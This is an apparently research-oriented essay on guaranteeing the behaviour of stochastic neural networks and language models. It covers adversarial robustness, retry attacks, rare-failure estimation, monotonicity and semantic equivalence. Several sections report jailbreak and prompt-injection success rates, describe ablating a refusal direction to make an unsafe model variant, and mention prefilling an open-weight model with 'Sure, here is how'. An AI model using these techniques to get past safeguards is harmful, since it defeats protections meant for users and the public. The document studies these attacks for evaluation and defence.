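Some researchers want worst-case guarantees even where there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. But if a powerful adversary tries to make a system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. A proof is better still, because it does not depend on the adversary's skill. It also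 needs no assumed distribution of inputs, so it stays valid when people start using the system differently. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) sets both low worst-case risk and low average risk as the ultimate goal.

### Attackers choose the input

A failure rate over a distribution does not apply to an attacker, whose inputs do not follow that distribution. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) measured the difference on a German-to-English translation model. They looked for inputs that make the translation extremely long, which wastes computation and can break software that expects a short text. They replaced every token of 100 sentences at random, 10,000 times each, and only 3 of the million translations were longer than 100 tokens. When they used the model's gradient to guide the search, about 10% of attacks produced a translation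 that long. One three-token input produced an output of 575 tokens.

One in ten of these attacks succeeded, and each took 800 steps, so there was one success per 8,000 steps, compared with one per 333,000 random inputs. A certified failure rate of 0.0003% under random replacement could therefore be correct even though an attacker would succeed in one attack out of ten.

Testing against known attacks does not close this gap. Carlini and colleagues point out that other researchers quickly broke most of the defences proposed up to 2019, often with attacks designed for the particular defence. Robustness means that no attack works, which a list of failed attacks cannot establish. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) therefore propose proofs as an alternative to an endless race with attackers. They verify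 small text classifiers against typing errors. One short film review has 2,951 possible misspelled versions under their rules, and their layer-by-layer bounds cover all of them with the same computation as running the network twice. They acknowledge that extending such methods to large models remains an open challenge.

Recent tests of language models show that a fixed list of prompts can miss many successful attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single harmful prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, while attacks spread over a whole conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. The attacker in these conversations reworded refused requests, adopted personas and escalated gradually, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse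 under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). But for Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Giving the attacker more attempts with the same prompts could not have lowered the rate, so the two tests must measure different kinds of attack, and neither gives an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

Some developers have automated the search for inputs that make their models fail. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained another model to look for such inputs.

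### Asking again

An attacker who cannot influence a random draw can still repeat it. If a request fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.001, an attacker has an even chance of success after 693 attempts. At p = 0.000001, it takes 693,000.

An attacker can resubmit the same image to a classifier that draws random numbers until one draw gives a wrong answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If an engineer fixes the random seed, repetition achieves nothing because the same image always gets the same answer. On average, persistent attackers do at least as well against the random version as against the fixed one. Lucas and colleagues conclude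 that they always do, but a fixed seed can be wrong on an image that most random draws would get right.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of repeating requests to language models. They used 313 undisguised harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They sent each request to five safety-trained models and drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

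| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests rose from 1 to 56. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 answers.

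Counting requests with at least one harmful answer magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer in a set of 10,000 harmless ones 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. But the result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms are not the main explanation, because if the judge is about equally accurate on all five models, false alarms can account for no more than about 18% of requests on any of them.

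Repeating an attack helps more in some cases than in others, as tests of prompt injection show. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate of 3.1% for one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.0% within 15 attempts. If every attack had a 3.1% chance on each independent attempt, 38% would succeed within 15 attempts. The observed 20.0% suggests that some attacks work often and others almost never.

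Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. An average failure rate therefore doesn't determine what a persistent attacker can achieve. Determining that requires a limit on p for each input, which the specification of Dvijotham and colleagues provides.

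### A small ε and a large number of requests

Suppose ε is 0.000001 and a model receives one million independent queries, each of which fails with exactly that probability. The expected number of failures is 1. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

A footnote in Angell and colleagues conflates the expected number of failures with the probability of at least one. It approximates that probability as nε, the number of queries times the failure probability per query, and sets it equal to 1. The approximation works only when nε is far below 1. If ε is one in a million, both quantities are about 0.01 for 10,000 queries. For three million queries, the expected number of failures is 3, which cannot be a probability, and the chance of at least one is 95%. The footnote is right that a model with nε = 1 over a day's queries would produce one harmful output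 a day on average.

The expected number of failures stays the same even if the queries are not independent. But if failures cluster, for instance because many people send the same prompt on the same day, more days will have no failures and more will have several.

At a billion queries a day, the same ε permits 1,000 failures a day. Keeping the chance of any failure in a day to 1% requires an ε of about 10⁻¹¹. To confirm that with 99% confidence by sampling alone, a tester would need about 460 billion answers without a failure, which is more than a year of the model's traffic. Real tests are much smaller. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when protective software was on. Even if future attacks resembled those scenarios, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible, at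 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 2.3%.

A worst-case guarantee avoids the problem, because a failure probability of zero stays zero no matter how many people use the model. These calculations assume that every query is as dangerous as the hardest one, but most people ask for nothing harmful, so the actual number of failures may be far below nε.

### Estimating rare failures

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, to reduce the number of samples needed. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight them to correct for the difference. If an answer a has probability p(a) under the original model and q(a) under the unsafe version, it counts as p(a)/q(a) if it is harmful and zero if it is harmless. The average over all the samples estimates the probability that the original model gives a harmful answer.

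Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the unsafe version. If we draw 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95% chance that none is harmful. If we draw 500 from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. We weight each harmful answer by 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the average over all 500 is about 0.0001, which matches the probability under the original model.

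Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by finding a direction in the network's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then partly removing it so that the model refuses less often. They can also mix in the original model's probabilities at every token, or switch back to it after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

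The method gives estimates, not proofs. Its estimates are right on average, but a single one can be much too low if the unsafe version rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original model does give. If such answers make up half of the harmful probability, a typical run will miss them and report about half the true value, and the samples will not show that anything is wrong. Mixing in the original model gives little protection. With an equal mix at every token, a 100-token answer can still be 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the mixture than under the original.

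The smallest estimates are also unchecked. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single requests to models that do not reason before they answer.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer who knows the failure probability of each test request still has to predict failures among the far larger number of requests that users send. Jones and colleagues forecast the failure probability of the worst request in a large set from the worst ones in a small set. They found that the logarithm of this probability tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability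 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Another reduction by a third gives −2.67, so the worst of 10,000 requests is forecast to fail with probability about 0.002. In practice, they fit this relationship to the ten highest failure probabilities in the test set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of these tests counted only one particular harmful sentence as a failure, because its probability is easy to compute, although a model can give the same instructions in other words. The estimator of Angell and colleagues removes this restriction.

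Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one request fails when the model answers each request once. This chance can be high even if no single request is likely to fail. For example, 100,000 requests that each fail with probability 0.00005 produce at least one failure 99% of the time.

These forecasts account for the volume of requests but not for attackers. They assume that users' requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast under easier conditions. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random into a test set and a deployment set, so for most of the supposedly unseen requests, the test set contained another rewording of the same request.

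Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's weights, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's answers. The researchers turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a small open model's vocabulary and send these as prompts. They then apply multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on image classifiers, to move towards prompts that produce longer and longer answers. They estimate that an answer reaches 20,000 tokens with probability 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both on high reasoning settings.

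The estimate for Claude took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer, too few for a reliable figure. Eshra and colleagues' method agreed with plain sampling on four less extreme cases, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities. They also warn that their figures do not estimate how often real users see such answers.

### A proof that a model stops

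Wang and colleagues showed that it is possible to prove a worst-case bound on output length for a model that generates sequences. Their specification requires that, for every input in a set, the model finishes within K tokens under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

They write the whole computation as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. One such variable for each ReLU records whether it is on or off. Decoding needs more variables because the model feeds each chosen token back into the network. Each step has one variable per token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the token with the highest score and 0 for the rest. Together, these variables select the numbers that enter the network at the next step.

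The program contains K copies of the network, one for each step. A solver searches for the input that keeps some other token ahead of the end-of-text token at every step by the widest possible margin. If that margin is negative, the end-of-text token must score highest at some step, so no allowed input can make the model write past the limit. If it is positive, the solver has found a counterexample.

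The verified model was tiny. It took an image of one to three handwritten digits and output a list of them, and the part that produced the list had 32 hidden units. The solver had 30 minutes per image. For small pixel changes, it proved that the list could not become longer than the correct one, but for larger changes it often ran out of time. The translation model that Wang and colleagues attacked was much larger, with layers of 1,024 units and an input vocabulary of more than 36,000 tokens, and they reported no proofs for it.

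The proof also depends on greedy decoding, since plain sampling could produce a list of any length. An engineer could stop the model after K tokens, but that might cut off an answer, whereas the proof shows that the model finishes by itself.

### Does the model's own randomness need a worst case?

The arguments about attackers, retries and volume are good reasons to demand a very small ε and to distrust an assumed distribution of inputs, but they don't show that a guarantee must treat the model's own draws as if an opponent chose them. The specification of Dvijotham and colleagues already covers any allowed input that an attacker picks. Its only distribution is over the latent variable, and the sampler's designer knows that distribution exactly. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, but they allow the defence to keep fresh random numbers secret if their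 distribution is public.

An opponent who can only repeat a draw is also much weaker than one who can choose it. In the running example f(x, z) = x + 0.1z, an opponent who chose z could make the output arbitrarily large. Someone who submits x = 1 a million times and keeps the largest output will typically reach about 1.48, which exceeds the limit of 1.3 but would not exceed a limit of 2. Similarly, if a language model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of producing some text on each request, a billion requests a day for a century would produce it with a probability below 10⁻³⁶.

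A provider who expects up to k attempts can therefore set ε to the acceptable total risk divided by k. For at most a 1% chance of any failure in 1,000 attempts, ε should be 0.00001. But k has to include the attempts of everyone who wants the same thing, since one person who obtains dangerous instructions can pass them on. Limiting the number of attempts per account does little if attackers can open thousands of accounts.

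Fixing the random seed would remove the benefit of exact repetition, but it can also weaken a defence. Lucas and colleagues tested this on DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before classification. Under attack, DiffPure labelled 88% of images correctly with random noise, 83% with two alternating noise patterns and 67% with one fixed pattern. The researchers conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal, not from randomness. Even so, accuracy fell by 21 points with the fixed pattern, perhaps because an attacker can tailor an image to noise that never changes.

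Another possible explanation is that the attack was less effective at finding bad inputs for the random version. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this problem. One randomised defence, Absorb, had a measured robustness of 82%, but carefully chosen additions to the prompt can push its true worst-case robustness far lower. For a language model, a fixed seed would also do nothing against a user who changes a word, because the new prompt changes the token probabilities and can lead to a different answer. (Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.)

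The case for treating the draws as random is strongest when a provider runs the model, uses fresh random numbers and can limit the number of attempts. It is weaker when attempts are easy to repeat and nobody counts them. It fails when the attacker controls the sampler. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can force an answer to begin with "Sure, here is how" and let the model continue from there. A bound on the model's ordinary draws, however small, does not limit what that person can obtain.

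How small ε has to be also depends on the harm. A company might tolerate a thousand rude answers a day, but for the most dangerous instructions even one failure may be too many. In that case ε must be far below one divided by the number of attempts. Sampling alone cannot confirm an ε that small, so the company would need a sound bound on the failure probability.

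## How to state that a random function is monotone

Most of the rules discussed so far concern one output at a time, but some compare two. For example, a larger house should not get a lower price estimate, and a longer criminal record should not improve a defendant's chance of bail. A network that draws no random numbers is monotone if f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. When a network samples, each input has many possible outputs, so the rule has to specify which to compare.

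### Five meanings

The table lists five versions of the rule for inputs x₁ < x₂, where z and z′ are independent draws. The last column applies each version to the running example, f(x, z) = x + 0.1z, at inputs 0.5 and 0.6.

| Meaning | Requirement | Running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared draw | P(f(x₁, z) > f(x₂, z)) ≤ ε | never out of order |
| Independent draws | P(f(x₁, z) > f(x₂, z′)) ≤ ε | out of order 24% of the time |
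| Averages | the mean output at x₁ is no higher than at x₂ | 0.5 and 0.6, in order |
| Dominance | for every t, the output exceeds t at least as often at x₂ as at x₁ | holds |
| Whole functions | with probability at least 1 − ε, the sampled function never falls anywhere | every sampled function rises |

With a shared draw, the noise cancels, so the output at 0.6 is always 0.1 higher. With independent draws, the order reverses whenever z exceeds z′ by more than 1. Reversals are more likely when the inputs are closer together. They happen 47% of the time when the inputs are 0.01 apart and 1% of the time when they are 0.33 apart. A rule about independent draws therefore needs a minimum gap between the inputs.

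If a sampled function is monotone over all its inputs with probability 1 − ε, the shared-draw version holds with the same ε. The reverse is not true, just as a low failure probability at each input does not make a single draw safe for all inputs. Suppose every sampled curve rises except for one dip, 0.01 wide, at a random place between 0 and 1. A given pair of inputs is then out of order on at most about 1% of draws, but no curve is monotone.

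When ε is zero, the shared-draw version implies dominance, which implies that the averages are in order. When ε is positive, dominance still holds to within ε, but the averages may be out of order. For example, if the output rises by 0.1 on 99% of draws and falls by 100 on the rest, the average falls by about 0.9.

Ordered averages do not imply stochastic dominance. Suppose the output is normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 at one input, and mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 at a larger one. The average rises, but the chance of an output below 0.2 also rises, from 0.1% to 2.3%, which dominance would rule out.

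Dominance depends only on the output distributions, so it does not imply the shared-draw version, which also depends on how the network uses z. For example, a model could output 0.5 + 0.1z at the smaller input and 0.6 − 0.1z at the larger one. Because −z has the same distribution as z, the outputs at each input are distributed exactly as in the running example. But with a shared draw, the order reverses whenever z is above 0.5, which happens 31% of the time, more often than with independent draws.

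When outputs are single numbers, dominance guarantees that some way of sharing randomness puts the outputs at all inputs in order at once. Fill and Machida describe one in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Realizable Monotonicity*. It draws one number u between 0 and 1 and returns, at every input, the value that the output stays below with probability u. The guarantee can fail when some outputs are not comparable, for example when each output is a pair of scores and one pair counts as higher only if neither of its scores is lower. Fill and Machida give four distributions for which dominance holds but no shared draw orders all four.

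### Sharing a seed in a language model

In a language model, sharing the draw means using the same random seed for both prompts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a common seed to compare different models. Sharing the seed leaves each model's output distribution unchanged, so the difference between two models' average scores stays the same. But it can change how often one model's answer beats another's and, with more than two models, their ranking. Likewise, for one model at two inputs, sharing the seed can affect direct comparisons between the outputs but cannot affect averages or dominance.

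A common seed doesn't necessarily put the answers in order either. PyTorch's default sampler works as if it added random noise to each token's log-probability and picked the token with the highest total. Suppose a model rates essays on a scale from 1 to 3, giving a weak essay 1 or 3 and a better essay 2 or 3, each with equal probability, so the better essay's ratings dominate. With independent draws, the weak essay gets the higher rating a quarter of the time. With a common seed, this still happens a sixth of the time, but it would never happen with the method that Fill and Machida describe.

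### The formulas of 2018

Dvijotham and colleagues use a shared draw. Their monotonicity specification reads

P(f(x₁, z) − f(x₂, z) ≥ 0) ≤ ε for all (x₁, x₂) in X with x₁ ≤ x₂.

Sharing the draw is right for the neural processes they study, where one draw determines a whole curve, but the formula as printed counts equality as a violation. Where x₁ = x₂, the difference is 0 on every draw, so the probability of a violation is 1 and every model fails for any ε below 1. It also penalises flat stretches, which a cumulative distribution function may have. Their explanation in words, that f(x₁, z) ≤ f(x₂, z) with high probability, allows equality.

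Replacing ≥ with > corrects the statement, but the proof method still gives no useful bound if X contains a pair of equal inputs. The difference for such a pair is always 0, so the upper bound G(z) cannot be negative anywhere in the box, and the theorem's bound on the failure probability is at least 1.

A margin solves both problems. We can require the inputs to differ by at least some amount, such as 0.05, which leaves out dips between closer inputs. Or we can count only drops of at least some size, such as 0.01, which allows smaller dips anywhere. Since G is the same for every pair, a proof would then cover whole functions, up to the chosen margin.

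The companion formula for convexity has its sign reversed. A curve is convex if it bends upward, so that its value at the midpoint of two inputs is no higher than the average of its values at the two inputs. The printed formula is

P((f(x₁, z) + f(x₂, z))/2 − f((x₁ + x₂)/2, z) ≥ 0) ≤ ε,

which treats exactly this case as a violation. For the convex curve x² between 0 and 1, the average of the end values is 0.5 and the midpoint value is 0.25. The difference is positive, so the curve fails. The formula therefore states midpoint concavity, and because it also counts equality, even a straight line fails. Swapping the signs and adding a margin gives the intended rule. Neither slip affects the paper's experiment, which used neither formula.

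### Networks that are monotone for every draw

Monotonicity is a partial exception to the argument that worst-case guarantees are false for models with Gaussian latent variables. In the running example, the output rises with x for every fixed z, however extreme, so a worst-case guarantee of shared-draw monotonicity is true and informative.

Research on monotone networks offers ways to obtain such guarantees, although it mostly concerns networks that draw no random numbers. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) calls a network partially monotone if its output never falls when certain inputs rise, for any fixed values of the other inputs. In a model that samples, z can be one of those other inputs.

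Some designs make a network monotone by construction. The simplest allows only non-negative weights on the inputs in question. But a ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative is convex, so it cannot represent a curve that levels off. Min-Max networks, which combine linear functions by taking minimums and maximums, can approximate any monotone function in theory, but Liu and colleagues report they work poorly in practice. Deep lattice networks do better but need many parameters.

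Liu and colleagues instead train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotone. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a negative weight, but it always rises for x from 0 to 1, because its slope is 2 up to 0.5 and 1 after that. A solver proves this by finding the lowest slope among the on-off patterns of the ReLUs that some input can produce. The pattern with only the second ReLU on would have slope −1, but no input produces it, because any x above 0.5 also turns on the first ReLU. The lowest possible slope is therefore 1, so the function is monotone.

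During training, they penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random points per step. If the proof fails, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. They check deeper networks two layers at a time, which is sufficient to prove monotonicity but can reject a network that is monotone as a whole. With 100 neurons in the first layer, checking two layers takes less than four seconds. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives another exact check, which goes through every linear piece of a network and also shows where monotonicity fails.

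The table compares the certified networks with three designs that are monotone by construction. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last row gives error, where lower is better.

| Task | Certified | Deep lattice | Min-Max | Non-negative weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict reoffending | 68.8% | 67.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Predict loan default | 65.2% | 65.1% | 64.9% | 65.1% |
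| Detect chest disease | 66.3% | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Predict blog comments | 0.158 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.168 |

The certified networks performed best on every task, but mostly by small margins. On chest disease, their advantage depended on also training the network that processes the X-ray images, which the deep lattice method cannot do. When that network was frozen, their accuracy fell to 62.3%, below every other method's. The comparison includes no unconstrained network, so it does not measure how much requiring monotonicity reduces performance.

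For a model with a latent variable z, the solver needs a bounded box of z values, so its proof leaves out the small probability that z falls outside the box. A design that is monotone in x by construction covers every z. Neither approach ensures that outputs are in the right order when z is drawn independently for each input. The running example is monotone for every z, but the outputs of two separate requests are still in the wrong order 24% of the time.

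### Testing the order of language models' forecasts

Language models usually receive each question as a separate request, and several studies have tested whether the answers are monotone. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked for forecasts of quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest or the men's 100-metre record. Each of their 50 questions covered 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and they took the median of several answers for each year.

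They measured disorder as (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the correct order, and called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. This threshold is lenient, since swapping the first and third of five forecasts gives exactly 0.2 and does not count as strong. The measure also penalises ties. Forecasts that stay flat for four years and then rise score 0.15, although they are never out of order.

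At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of questions and GPT-4 on 16%, compared with 26% and 12% at temperature 0.5. The higher temperature may look better partly because its medians came from six answers instead of three. These models are long out of date, but the results show that taking a median did not eliminate the violations.

Ordered medians are a weaker requirement than dominance, which orders every percentile. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 100-metre record between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030. The middle of the range falls, as it should, but the upper end rises, even though a record can never get slower.

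They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's record slightly better or worse. In 5% of cases at temperature 0, a change moved the answer in the wrong direction, for example from "no" to "undecided" after the record got worse. Only ten cases were complete reversals between yes and no.

Recent models still give out-of-order answers to related questions asked separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked for the probabilities of six nested events, such as a share price falling below a series of thresholds. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026, but 90% for below $140, even though any close below $140 is also below $150. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on this rule and two other rules of probability, and in separate chats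 almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When a single dialogue contained all the related questions, so that the model could see its earlier answers, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of such violations for GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities for neighbouring questions in a nested series were out of order by 1.9 percentage points on average, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Averaging ten runs per question reduced this by 53%. If the true averages were in order and the noise were roughly normal, it should have fallen by at least 68%. Some of the true averages are therefore probably out of order, and more runs would not fix that.

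Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for all the related questions. This reduced violations by 83% and a standard measure of forecasting error by 9.3%. However, removing violations does not guarantee more accurate forecasts. When they asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the numbers itself, every violation disappeared but the error rose by 4%.

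### Choosing by how the output is used

Someone who samples a curve from a neural process and searches it for the best point needs the whole curve to be monotone, so the specification should use a shared draw. Two loan applicants whose scores come from separate requests get independent draws, so the stronger applicant can get the lower score even if a shared draw would have put the scores in order. The lender could average several draws for each applicant. In the running example, averaging ten draws per input reduces the chance of a wrong order from 24% to 1.3%.

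Dominance may be enough if each applicant only has to exceed a threshold, because it gives the stronger applicant at least as good a chance of passing at every threshold. A weaker applicant can still pass by luck while a stronger one fails, which some lenders may not accept. Ordered averages are enough when only totals matter, as when a shop adds up thousands of sampled demand figures to decide how much to stock. A forecaster who publishes two numbers side by side needs those two numbers to be in order, and can request both in one dialogue or reconcile them before publication.

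## What counts as the same meaning

Two texts are harder to compare than two numbers, even once someone has decided which draws to compare. Dvijotham and colleagues want a translation model to give semantically equivalent outputs (ones with the same meaning, even if the wording differs) when its input changes in innocuous ways. This is the first example in their paper, but their formal specification cannot express it, because a linear inequality on a network's outputs does not capture sameness of meaning. The requirement also does not define which input changes are innocuous or when two outputs mean the same.

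### Which input changes are innocuous

The most concrete definition of "the same meaning" is a list of allowed changes. Huang and colleagues verified text classifiers against synonym replacements as well as typing errors. They took word pairs from a database of paraphrases, filtered them by part of speech, and allowed up to three replacements per film review. Reviews in the test set had at most 49 variants with one replacement, 674 with up to two, and 5,136 with up to three.

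A computer can run the classifier on 5,136 variants. If the label never changes, this gives a worst-case guarantee for the list without a verifier. An ordinarily trained classifier labelled 84.8% of reviews correctly, but only 69.8% under every allowed replacement. An attack that searched for harmful replacements had left 71.3% correct, so it missed some. A classifier trained to be verifiable labelled 81.7% correctly, and 76.5% under every replacement.

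For longer lists, Huang and colleagues compute bounds. The network represents each word by a vector, called its embedding, and a review by the list of its words' vectors. Suppose three replacements move this list by a, b and c. Making all three moves it by a + b + c, which is the average of 3a, 3b and 3c. The bounds therefore use a region whose corners are the original review and the points reached by tripling the shift from each individual replacement. This region contains every review with up to three replacements, and layer-by-layer bounds can cover it all at once. These bounds were very loose for networks without verifiable training. Embeddings that place synonyms closer together increased the number of verified reviews by up to 33.2%.

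A synonym list is easy to check, but it only roughly matches the set of changes that should not affect a model's output. In one counterexample, replacing "provides" with "gives" changed the classifier's label from positive to negative, which is clearly a mistake. Whether a change matters can also depend on the task. In another counterexample, "fails loudly" became "fails aloud". The review is still unfavourable, so a sentiment classifier should keep its label, but a translator could reasonably translate the two phrases differently. The list also leaves out every paraphrase that restructures a sentence.

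Other researchers copy the specification used for images and require the same label for every vector in a small ball around the original embedding. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that almost none of these vectors correspond to text, since a ball contains infinitely many points and a vocabulary is finite. A proof for the ball covers any real words inside it, but the original may be the only one. A single vector that gets a different label can also stop a verifier from proving the property for any ball that contains it, even if that vector corresponds to no word. The ball may also include words with a different meaning, because embeddings can put "good" close to "bad".

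The balls in the experiments allowed changes of only 0.001 or 0.01 per coordinate in a space about 3.17 across, so even the larger ball probably contained no other word.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose rules that rewrite text, such as one that negates a sentence. Their specification requires the average accuracy on the rewritten texts to be at most a chosen margin below the accuracy on the originals. Rules can produce sentences far from the original, but because the specification uses an average, a classifier can meet it and still misclassify some rewrites. A rule also need not preserve meaning. Negation reverses the meaning, so the classifier has to reverse its label.

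Training for robustness on balls did not reliably help with such sentences. For small fully connected networks, training with the smaller ball lowered accuracy on reviews with mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%. For convolutional networks, accuracy on negated reviews rose from 38% to 50%, no better than guessing. BERT, a much larger pretrained model, reached 79% on negation without such training. Some test labels are debatable, though. One template produces sentences like "This horror movie is not extremely boring" and counts them as positive reviews.

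Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, build the set of allowed inputs from examples. In one case, a chatbot must recognise when someone asks whether it is human, which people can ask in many ways. They take one such question, generate rewrites, embed them all and enclose the points in a box, which they call a semantic subspace. A verifier then checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

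The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit better than a box, but it is infeasible to compute in many dimensions. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the box to follow the points. In two dimensions, an upright box around points within 0.05 of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) may have an area of about 1.1, while a rotated box has an area of 0.14.

They found that small balls are easy to verify but contain few unseen sentences of the right kind, and that enlarging the balls to include more makes them harder to verify. Semantic subspaces did better on both counts, partly because of their size and partly their shape. But most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and people can't inspect which sentences it covers because there is no general way to turn a vector back into text.

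A box can also contain sentences whose meaning differs from the original's. One question in Casadio and colleagues' data was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model rewrote it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", leaving out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the vector for this rewrite lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. Casadio and colleagues therefore measure such errors and recommend reporting them alongside the share of boxes verified.

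### When two sampled answers agree

These methods all concern classifiers, whose labels are easy to compare. For a model that samples text, suppose everyone accepts that two inputs are innocuous variants of each other, and the model answers each with an independent draw. The demand for equivalent outputs could then mean any of the following:

- Agreement: the two answers mean the same with probability at least 1 − ε.
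- Closeness: the two inputs lead to nearly the same distribution over meanings. One measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of meanings. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Oracle: both answers pass the same oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether a finished output is acceptable, with probability at least 1 − ε.

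These can give opposite results. Suppose a model translates "We met by the bank" and "We met next to the bank" into French, which has different words for a riverbank and a financial bank. The table compares three possible models. The last two columns give the probability that both translations pass, for an oracle that accepts either reading and for one that accepts only the river reading.

| Model | Answers agree | Distance | Either reading accepted | Only river accepted |
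| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River or money, 50/50, for both wordings | 50% | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Always river for one wording, always money for the other | 0% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Always "bench", for both wordings | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 50/50 model satisfies closeness perfectly and fails agreement for any ε below 0.5. The model that always writes "bench" satisfies both but is always wrong.

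Agreement is stricter than closeness. If p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of meaning c for the two inputs, the answers agree with probability

Σ p(c)q(c) ≤ Σ min(p(c), q(c)) = 1 − distance.

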